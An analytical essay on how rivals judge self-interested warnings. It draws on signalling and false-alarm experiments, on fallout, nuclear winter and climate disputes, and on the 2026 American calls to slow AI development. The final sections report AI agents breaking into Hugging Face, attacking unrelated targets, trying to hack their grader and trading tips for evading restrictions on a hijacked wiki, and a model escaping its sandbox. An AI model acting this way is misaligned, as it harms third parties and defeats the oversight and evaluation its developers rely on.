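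A listener can become more suspicious and still end up worse off, as an invented example shows. Alder believes that a risk is 10%. If Alder doesn't disclose that it would gain from a pause, it says 15%, and a mildly suspicious Birch acts on 13%. If Alder does disclose this, it says 30%, and Birch acts on 20%. Birch takes 10 percentage points off the warning instead of 2, but its error grows from 3 points to 10.

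Laboratory experiments, however, have produced mixed results on whether disclosure helps, Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with a conflict of interest seldom lie on purpose, and the same is probably true of many people who warn about AI. Telling Beijing that Anthropic would gain from a slowdown does not show it how much, if at all, that gain has biased an honest researcher's judgment.

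Rivals are probably in less danger of believing too much than the people in these experiments were. A patient may follow a doctor's doubtful advice, or not ask for a second opinion, for fear of giving offence, but a government has little reason to worry about offending a foreign company. What the experiments found about advisers seems more likely to carry over, since a company that expects its rival to discount its figures has a reason to inflate them.

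### An adviser that warns too often

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied false alarms by having psychology students at the University of Washington manage road maintenance for an imaginary town. On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account.

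Most students also had a computer aid that told them whether to salt. The experimenters varied how high the chance of frost had to be before the aid recommended salting, and also showed some of the students the chance of frost as a percentage. They analysed 354 of the 388 participants, excluding those who seemed not to take the task seriously or who salted every night.

| The aid advises salting from | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Cost per night if obeyed | Actual cost, advice only | Actual cost, advice and percentage |
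|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are averages that depend on the chance of frost each night, not on whether the roads happened to freeze.

The best possible aid advised salting once the risk reached 20%, and it gave a false alarm 64% of the time. A receiver who counts every false alarm as an error will therefore underrate a good adviser.

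The students followed the most alarmist aid less. With the 20% aid, their decisions matched its advice about 16% more often than those of students with no aid. With the 10% aid, they matched only 5% more often. Their trust in the forecasts, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 2.63 with the 20% aid and 2.33 with the 10% aid. The researchers called the effect moderate and concluded that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

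Even the alarmist aid was worth following, since anyone who always took its advice would have lost an average of $963 a night. Students who had only that advice lost $1,084, as much as those who had no aid. They lost money by ignoring a machine that had no stake in their decisions, unlike the receivers in the guessing games, who lost points by believing an interested stranger too much.

Distrust may not be the only explanation. LeClerc notes that people tend to gamble when they must choose between a certain loss and a possible larger one, and a rival asked to pause faces the same choice. People also tend to underestimate rare events that they learn about from experience rather than from a description. After many nights without frost, a student may think frost unlikely but still trust the aid as much as before. A government that stops responding to AI warnings after several uneventful years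 may likewise have changed its mind about the danger, the sender or both.

Giving fewer warnings did not solve the problem. The 40% aid gave only eight false alarms, and students trusted it slightly more than any of the others. But it missed 11 of the 18 frosts, and the students' decisions matched its advice no more often than those of students who never saw it. Stating the chance of frost worked better, saving about $50 a night on average, while moving from the 20% aid to the 30% aid saved students with advice only about $16. This is a reason for an AI developer to publish its estimate of a risk together with its request, so that a rival with more to lose from a pause can apply its own threshold.

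### Tornadoes and other real alarms

Outside the laboratory, false alarms can lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records of tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

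An increase of this size could occur even if most people still heeded warnings. Suppose people who ignore a tornado warning are ten times as likely to die as those who take shelter. If the share of people who ignore it rose from 20% to 26%, deaths would rise by a fifth.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) point out that casualty figures are only indirect evidence of what people did. They interviewed residents within a month of severe storms about whether they had taken protective action. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to a warning, but not how common they thought false alarms were.

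This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people keep track of false alarms. If residents of a county don't know that its warnings are unusually unreliable, it is unclear why they respond differently. They may learn a habit without being able to report how often the warnings were false, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way.

People also disagreed widely on what a false alarm is. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. A family that sees a tornado pass just outside the area may well think the warning was right. Rival governments can disagree even more easily about whether a warning came true, for example if a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model and repairs it before anybody is hurt.

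Many earlier studies found no effect from false alarms. Trainor and colleagues list examples on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes. LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricane evacuations suggesting that most people who leave home unnecessarily would leave again in a future emergency. False alarms also aren't needed to explain why people stay put. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents didn't obey mandatory evacuation orders, though officials had warned of "certain death". Residents worry about the cost of travel, danger on the roads and looting.

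Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the alarms. About 74% of American tornado warnings were false over the five years before the interviews, but the rest were right, so people had regular reminders that tornadoes do come. After repeated false evacuation alarms in the American town of Carnation, the mayor still drove up to the evacuation site each time and waited, but "nobody's coming up", he told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. This is one anecdote, but it shows that people can stop responding altogether. Warnings of an unprecedented AI disaster may be more like Carnation's alarm than like tornado warnings, because there are no true alarms to restore trust.

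Research on warning systems in cars, which LeClerc also cites, links tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise what caused them. After a false alarm, Alder can explain exactly why its test wrongly flagged a harmless method, so that Birch has less reason to blame Alder's motives.

### From students and storms to rival governments

A weather forecaster gains nothing when a family spends an hour in the basement, so a false alarm may make the family think the forecaster is unskilled or too cautious, but probably not dishonest. Birch's trust in Alder collapsed after one false alarm because Birch suspected manipulation. Weather warnings lose some of their force after false alarms even when no one suspects the forecaster's motives, which suggests that a rival's warnings would lose more.

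An AI developer could also give up more by obeying a warning than the people in these studies did. Taking shelter takes a family an hour, and salting a road cost the students a fifth of what an accident would. A developer that paused for a year could lose its place in the market, so even a small loss of trust might be enough to make it carry on.

Students in guessing games probably trust each other more than rivals do. The students meet as strangers with no history of spying or sanctions, and Minozzi and Woon paid their participants only $20.90 on average. When Wang, Spezio and Camerer filmed senders' eyes during such a game, the senders' pupils widened more for bigger deceptions, which may be a sign of guilt or mental effort. In a government, one office may collect the evidence, another write the warning and a third deliver it, so nobody feels responsible for the exaggeration.

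Rivals also care about their relative position, which most of these games leave out. In one set of experiments, where the sender's and receiver's interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes matched, some senders lied even when interests matched, apparently to stop the receiver from earning more than they did. A state that would accept a loss to keep another from getting ahead has the same reason to mislead.

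Expertise may help ministries avoid the simplest of these mistakes, but they usually have less information than the students did. Cai and Wang's receivers knew exactly how biased the sender was and saw the true number after every round, yet the researchers found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. A government has to guess at a foreign company's bias and may never find out whether the danger was real.

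## Historical cases: fallout, nuclear winter and climate warnings heard as ploys

Rival governments have argued before over shared dangers, including radioactive fallout, nuclear winter and climate change. In each of these three disputes, one side took a warning for a ploy, and later research shows fairly well how real the danger was.

### The Soviet test halt of 1958

Fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the atmosphere and that later comes down, sometimes thousands of miles away. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research centre that publishes declassified documents. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one man's death.

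At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. In *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958) told China's premier that the tests were already harming innocent people in all countries and that "we cannot allow the health of mankind to suffer irreparable harm". He added that if the Americans and British kept testing, his government would no longer consider itself bound by its pledge.

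The timing of the Soviet announcement looked suspicious. American monitors had just detected six Soviet tests in nine days, according to The Press' *Atom Tests by Soviet* (1958), and the United States was about to begin its own series. The Soviet Union gave up little by halting then, while complying would have meant the Americans giving up a whole series. Washington called the announcement a propaganda manoeuvre within an hour and warned that Moscow could secretly break its promise at any time, according to Papers Past's *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move*. President Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that Moscow had promised a halt in "bold headlines" and taken it back in "small type". He also denied the danger, writing that American tests "cannot appreciably affect human health".

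The Americans had considered much the same move. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* that he had suggested announcing a two-year halt to nuclear testing, to follow the coming American series, because intelligence officials expected a Soviet announcement within days. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, and senior Pentagon officials opposed the idea, and the group dropped it. Dulles then said publicly, according to The Press' *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958), that the United States could not adopt such a plan merely for propaganda purposes. The implied charge that Moscow was acting for propaganda was probably fair, but it would have applied equally to Dulles's own plan.

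The Soviet Union's potential military gain from a test halt was harder to judge. Quarles (1958), the deputy defence secretary, accepted in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)* that the United States was ahead in warhead design and that the Soviets would catch up more slowly without tests. He still thought a halt would work to America's "distinct disadvantage", partly because the country needed more tests to develop missile defences and better missile warheads. A National Security Council working group under the physicist Hans Bethe had secret estimates of both arsenals but couldn't agree whether a halt would help or hurt the United States.

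The receiver of the warnings also had a motive. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, while its internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. In March 1958 it also announced that instruments had detected an underground test from no more than about 250 miles away, which made a ban look hard to police. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958) recounted that the commission corrected the figure to 2,320 miles after the journalist I. F. Stone questioned it. One commissioner called the error inadvertent, but the federation thought it was part of a pattern and also accused the commission of interpreting fallout data too optimistically.

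### Sakharov's calculation

The best-known Soviet estimate of the harm from fallout began as a propaganda assignment. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet bomb programme, asked the weapons designer Andrei Sakharov in 1957 to write an article denouncing the American "clean bomb", a design meant to leave less radioactive debris. Sakharov took the assignment more seriously than propaganda required and estimated the harm.

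In the resulting paper, Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, worked out how many people a one-megaton explosion would eventually harm, even if the bomb was clean:

1. Neutrons from the explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that takes thousands of years to decay and enters everybody's body. Over that time, the dose adds up to 0.00075 roentgens (a unit of radiation) per head of population.
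2. Sakharov expected an average population of 30 billion, which makes a combined dose of 22.5 million roentgens.
3. He assumed about three serious illnesses or early deaths for every 10,000 roentgens, however thinly people share the dose. That gives roughly 6,600 victims.
4. Strontium and caesium, which decay faster, add about half as many again, for a total of 10,000.

He put the tests up to then at 50 megatons, and so their victims at 500,000.

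Eisenhower and Sakharov contradicted each other less than it seems. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022), a later check of Sakharov's paper, notes that on his figures the carbon-14 would at first harm about 40 people a year worldwide. That is too few to detect statistically among all the other cases of cancer and hereditary disease. The risk to any one person was tiny, as American officials maintained, but the total over thousands of years was enormous. The two sides disagreed largely about whether such a total mattered.

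Sakharov's estimate has held up well, partly by luck. Scaled up to all atmospheric tests, his figure for carbon-14 comes to 3 million victims. Von Hippel gets 1.3 to 5.2 million using later dose estimates from the United Nations and risk estimates from the US National Academies. Sakharov assumed too large a population and too low a cancer risk, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Both estimates depend on the assumption that harm stays proportional to dose at even the smallest doses, which a Swedish delegate to the UN was already questioning in 1958.

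The Soviet government did not act as if it believed its own warning about fallout. When Sakharov tried to talk Khrushchev out of further tests, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. From 1958 to 1962 the Soviet Union exploded 236 megatons, about three times as much as the United States, Britain and France together. Anyone who judged the danger by Soviet conduct would have wrongly concluded that fallout was harmless.

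### How outsiders measured the fallout

American officials didn't have to rely on a Soviet scientist for information about fallout. The United Nations had set up a scientific committee on radiation at the suggestion of the United States, with members from both blocs. The Americans had helped to build 94 monitoring stations in 14 countries and analysed some 25,000 samples, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958).

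In August 1958 the committee concluded that ending test explosions would benefit human health, as would avoiding unnecessary exposure to medical and industrial radiation. It also said that its estimates might be too low or too high. The New Zealand Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* reported that the Soviet Union wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to tests, but lost the vote ten to three.

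American diplomats had dreaded the report. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a secret cable sent while the committee was still drafting, predicted that readers would overlook the finding that tests were far less hazardous than medical and natural radiation. On the draft's most pessimistic assumptions, its ranges for leukaemia, bone tumours and major genetic defects added up to between 9,000 and 320,000 cases a year. That December, the Soviet delegate Valerian Zorin told the General Assembly that continued testing could cause 3.75 million such cases in a generation, or about 125,000 a year over thirty years. His figure was within the draft's range, but he didn't mention how wide that range was.

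Still, Zorin could choose only from findings that American scientists had also signed. The Swedish delegate pointed out that the committee had adopted the scientific parts of the report unanimously and divided only over the political conclusion. Later evidence was even harder to dismiss as one side's invention. *Incisors in the heartland*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that researchers in communist Czechoslovakia and several Western European countries also found sharp increases. A physician presented the St. Louis results to the US Senate in support of a treaty. The IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, credits the radiation committee's 1958 and 1962 reports with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty.

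Measurement also helped reduce the fear of cheating. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton or more, but only 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The resulting moratorium collapsed in 1961, and negotiators never agreed on inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes.

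The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could therefore stop producing most of the fallout and still develop weapons, so their militaries could accept the treaty without putting much faith in the warnings about fallout's health effects. Protests and the Cuban missile crisis also helped bring about the treaty, so it is impossible to say how much the science contributed.

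### Nuclear winter

The dispute over nuclear winter depended much more on models, because nobody can measure a nuclear winter without a nuclear war. It began with Western scientists. In *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War* (1982), an article for the Swedish journal *Ambio*, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil would block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere for weeks.

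In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), published in *Science*, Richard Turco and four American colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, estimated that a war of 5,000 megatons could lower temperatures in continental interiors to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons might have a similar effect if they set enough cities on fire. Their model was a single column of air above dry land, so it left out the warmth that oceans supply and winds carry.

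Sagan publicised the nuclear winter results weeks before the paper appeared and later argued for deep cuts in both arsenals. That autumn the United States began stationing new missiles in Western Europe, which Moscow had spent years trying to prevent. The Soviet government therefore stood to gain from the warning, even though it hadn't issued it.

The Soviet government made use of the warnings about nuclear winter. Soviet scientists appeared with their American colleagues to describe the danger, and Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow ran a simulation that also showed severe cooling. Their result was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because they relied on American work for both their climate model and their estimate of the amount of smoke.

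Much later a stronger accusation appeared. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had created the nuclear winter story to stop the missiles, and Earley published this in *Comrade J* (2008). The claims about nuclear winter differ greatly in how much supports them:

- Crutzen, Birks, Turco and their colleagues published their assumptions and methods, so other scientists could repeat the calculations, and did.
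- Soviet propagandists used the idea openly, which leaves little room for doubt that they used it.
- The claim that the KGB invented it depends on one defector's account, and nobody has published a KGB document that confirms it. The KGB may well have spread the idea in Europe, but that would explain the publicity and not the physics.

New research at first favoured the sceptics. *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a three-dimensional model that included the oceans' warmth and found a milder and shorter cooling. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests across Asia. Too little smoke rose high enough to do so, and he later admitted the mistake. People who already thought nuclear winter was a political invention could now cite a false alarm.

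Simulations on more powerful computers later revived the warning. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, who had by then moved to the United States, simulated a war that used most of the American and Russian arsenals. They found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The world would cool by 7 to 8 °C on average for years and would still be 4 °C colder after a decade.

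Scientists still dispute how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues, mostly at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found that a war between India and Pakistan would send up far too little for a nuclear winter. Robock and others objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel. A suspicious reader could discount claims from Los Alamos as easily as claims from Moscow, but would learn more by checking how much fuel a modern city contains. The US National Academies, in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), also found large uncertainties about the fires and the smoke. Severe cooling after a large war is a well-supported possibility, but how far temperatures would fall is still uncertain.

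It is hard to find anyone with power who changed course because of the warnings about nuclear winter. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter might be possible and treated it as another reason for deterrence and for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the Russian and American models had been a great stimulus to act. He may have meant it, but the failing Soviet economy also gave him strong reasons to want a cheaper arms race.

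### China and the "low-carbon plot"

By the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, scientists from nearly every country, including China, had endorsed the warning that greenhouse gases were heating the planet. Chinese suspicion fell mainly on the Western governments asking for emissions limits. Those governments did have something to gain, because China was by then the largest emitter and a strong industrial competitor, and the US House of Representatives had just passed a bill that could have made importers pay for the carbon in some foreign goods.

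One proposal at Copenhagen was to halve the world's emissions by 2050 while rich countries cut theirs by 80%. Even with that larger cut by rich countries, poorer countries could have had to reduce their emissions while their populations and economies were growing. Suppose each group emitted 50 of the world's 100 units. Halving the total would leave 50 units, with 10 for the rich countries and 40 for the poorer ones, a fifth less than before. Mark Lynas, who was in the room with the Maldives' delegation, reported in the *Guardian* that China's negotiator insisted on removing both targets.

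Ding Zhongli, a geologist and a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the most careful version of this objection. In *Control of atmospheric CO2 concentrations by 2050* (2009), he and his colleagues proposed giving every person an equal share of emissions, counted from 1900. By that measure, most of the large rich countries had already used more than their share. In a 2010 television interview, he said that one international plan would have given 44% of future emissions to 1.1 billion people in rich countries and 56% to the other 5.5 billion, and he asked the interviewer whether Chinese people counted as human beings. On those figures, people in rich countries would have received about four times as much each.

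Ding also thought that scientists overstated how precisely they could link carbon dioxide to temperature, but his argument about shares would be just as strong if they were right. Gou Hongyang went much further in *Low-Carbon Plot* (2010), a popular book that presented warnings about global warming as a scheme by rich countries to hold back developing ones. In 2012, Donald Trump made the reverse accusation, writing that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. Both men inferred from the warners' supposed interests that the danger was doubtful, but the warming continued.

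China's government never adopted Gou's view. It had published a national climate programme in 2007, and its promises grew over the following years.

| Year | What China promised |
|---|---|
| 2009 | To emit 40–45% less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 2020 than in 2005 |
| 2014 | To reach its peak in emissions around 2030 |
| 2020 | To peak before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060 |
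| 2025 | To cut net greenhouse gas emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035 |

The first promise allowed emissions to grow substantially. If the economy tripled and emissions per unit of output fell by 45%, total emissions would rise by 65%. The 2025 promise was the first to include an absolute cut.

The evidence for warming grew stronger over these years, but it probably explains the least of China's shift, because Beijing had accepted the basic science before it resisted the targets at Copenhagen. China's interests changed more. Severe smog in 2013 made burning coal unpopular in Chinese cities, and Chinese companies came to dominate the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, so other countries' climate policies now brought them customers. The terms also changed. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target rather than being assigned a share of a global budget.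 Ding himself later led a large Academy of Sciences project on how China could become carbon neutral.

These changes overlapped, so nobody can measure exactly how much each contributed. But China seems to have been able to commit itself without first deciding that Western governments had been sincere.

### What three chosen cases can show

These cases show that a warning can be true and still benefit whoever gives it, and that suspicion of it can fade or stop mattering. They can't show how often such warnings are exaggerated, because people remember these disputes partly for the seriousness of the dangers, and histories would seldom record a rival's groundless warning that everyone ignored. To estimate that rate, a historian would need a list of all hazard warnings between rivals, including the forgotten ones.

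The three dangers also differ from those of AI in how much an outsider could find out without the sender's help.

| Danger | What outsiders could measure | What they had to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Strontium in milk and teeth, explosions in the atmosphere | Illness from very small doses |
| Nuclear winter | Smoke from ordinary fires, cooling after volcanic eruptions | Smoke from burning cities and how long it would last |
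| Climate change | Temperatures, carbon dioxide, melting ice | The speed and harm of future warming |
| Advanced AI | The behaviour of released models and of their own | The behaviour of a rival's unreleased models and of models nobody has built |

Fallout was the easiest hazard to check, because it crossed borders and Soviet chemists could test the rain without American permission. When an American company warns of a fault it has seen in an unreleased model, a Chinese developer can't examine that model. The developer can look for the same fault in its own models, whereas nobody could run a comparable test for nuclear winter, but finding nothing may mean only that its models work differently or are not yet capable enough to show the fault.

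## The 2026 American calls for a slowdown, tested as warnings

Chinese developers faced this difficulty in 2026, when people at the leading American AI companies warned that the technology was advancing too fast to control. The American companies were also warning each other, and American competitors could often check things that Chinese ones couldn't.

### What the employees and Amodei asked for

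In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. More than half of the signatories worked for companies other than Anthropic, so a wish to protect Anthropic's lead can't explain the whole list. But almost all of them worked for American companies, which would all gain if Chinese developers slowed down.

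In September, Amodei listed the dangers as losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two developments had convinced him that a slowdown was necessary. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them.

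The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027, which is unusually definite for a hazard warning. He gave no probability, so a rival can't work out how much trust to withdraw if nothing happens by then. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, did give a probability, putting the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

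Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. It turned the September plan into an outline for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

| Who would have to act | September essay | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies in the United States and other democracies | Admit outside evaluators, then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Assess the risks of internal models too, and wait before using a new model to improve the next |
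| Democratic governments | Require the evaluators and support the companies' coordination | Test models, and block training runs if necessary |
| China | Coordinate with democratic governments, perhaps starting with a ban on AI-made biological weapons | Coordinate on safety while American chip controls stay in place |

The September steps start with one company, then extend to one group of countries and then to the world, though Amodei wrote that they need not happen strictly in that order. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) thinks the most far-reaching idea in the second essay is the power to stop a training run even without an imminent risk. Five months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had asked only for a power to block or reverse a model's release.

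Neither plan has China slow down first. Amodei asks mostly for action by American companies and the US government, and China comes in last, as a partner in talks.

### A shared danger and an American lead

Amodei also wants China to stay behind. In the second essay, he called a complete stop undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

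Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, explained how the two aims fit together. It put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It warned that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments might not dare to regulate them. Anthropic supported safety talks with China, but thought their prospects were "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

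If the lead was six months in May, Anthropic wanted to double or quadruple it. Anthropic has published this aim, so a reader in Beijing doesn't have to guess where its interests lie.

That openness makes it less plausible that Anthropic is trying to trick China into pausing, since a company doing that would hardly announce that it also wanted China further behind. Chip controls slow Chinese developers whether or not they believe in the danger, so Anthropic doesn't need to deceive them to get this part of what it wants. If the warnings serve Anthropic's rivalry with China, they probably do so by persuading Washington.

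### How Altman, Musk and Trump responded

Shortly before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On the day the essay appeared, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and the head of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

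These companies gave up nothing by agreeing, and a company behind the leader has reason to welcome a call for the leader to slow down. OpenAI's actions are better evidence. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Parekh notes that OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. These pauses began before or around the time of Amodei's essay, so OpenAI seems to have had its own reasons for them.

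On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Parekh points out that they proposed no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement.

President Trump answered the September call with what Leavy described as a storm of posts about winning the race on Truth Social, his social network. He has dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). His administration did take some precautions. Amodei credited the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommended steps similar to using outside evaluators.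 But even if the Chinese government had believed all of Amodei's warning, it couldn't have counted on the United States to slow down in return.

### Does Anthropic accept the limits it asks of others?

Anthropic mostly accepts the restraints it asks of other American companies. It admitted outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, Nolan reports. The laws Amodei wants would allow a government agency to stop Anthropic's own training runs. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they have complied with the new rules.

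Acting alone, Anthropic has set itself a looser limit than Amodei recommended. It now waits 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the period might grow.

In September he had suggested that a law could slow companies down either by capping the computing power used for capabilities research or by blocking models that pass some level of capability without matching safeguards. By November he preferred blocking models. The leading company would reach the capability limit first, so this choice doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. But if Anthropic also has the best safeguards, it may be able to proceed while its competitors have to wait.

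Amodei wants chip controls for Chinese developers that no American developer would face. In December he said that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). That condition would at least apply equally to both countries, and a developer that stops alone does risk losing its place. In a commentary on Amodei's first essay, Stephen Downes quoted Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted. Still, Anthropic offers to take only small steps before others act.

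### Does Anthropic give anything up now?

Anthropic has slowed some of its capability work. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident forced the delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

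How much of Anthropic's lead six weeks represents depends on the rival. It is nearly half if the nearest American competitor is three months behind, and about 15% if the nearest Chinese developer is nine months behind.

Anthropic also benefited from the delay. It moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which helps protect its models from theft. Its shares, first sold to the public earlier that month, were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

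The 14-day wait is probably a much smaller sacrifice, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose a new model would make Anthropic's research 20% faster. A 14-day wait would set the research back by less than three days, and a 90-day wait by 18. But if self-improvement took off and each model could build its successor in two weeks, a 14-day wait would double the time between generations. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic substantially only if Amodei is right about self-improvement.

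That makes the wait a sensible precaution but poor proof of sincerity, since it hurts Anthropic mainly when the warning is true. The training delay is better proof, since losing six weeks sets Anthropic back about the same amount whether or not the warning is true. A rival can't see when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, but the evaluators inside the company might be able to confirm it.

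Neither measure stops capability research in general. METR, the American nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that it isn't always obvious when the company had a choice.

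### Can a rival check the evidence?

Outsiders can check much of the evidence about hacking. The Hugging Face attack hit another organisation's systems, and METR published an investigation of it. Researchers later discovered that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions. OpenAI had kept the episode quiet, according to Nolan. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Firefox's code is public, so programmers in Beijing can inspect the fixes.

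Amodei's main example is a competitor's accident. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the example looks less like an attempt to embarrass OpenAI.

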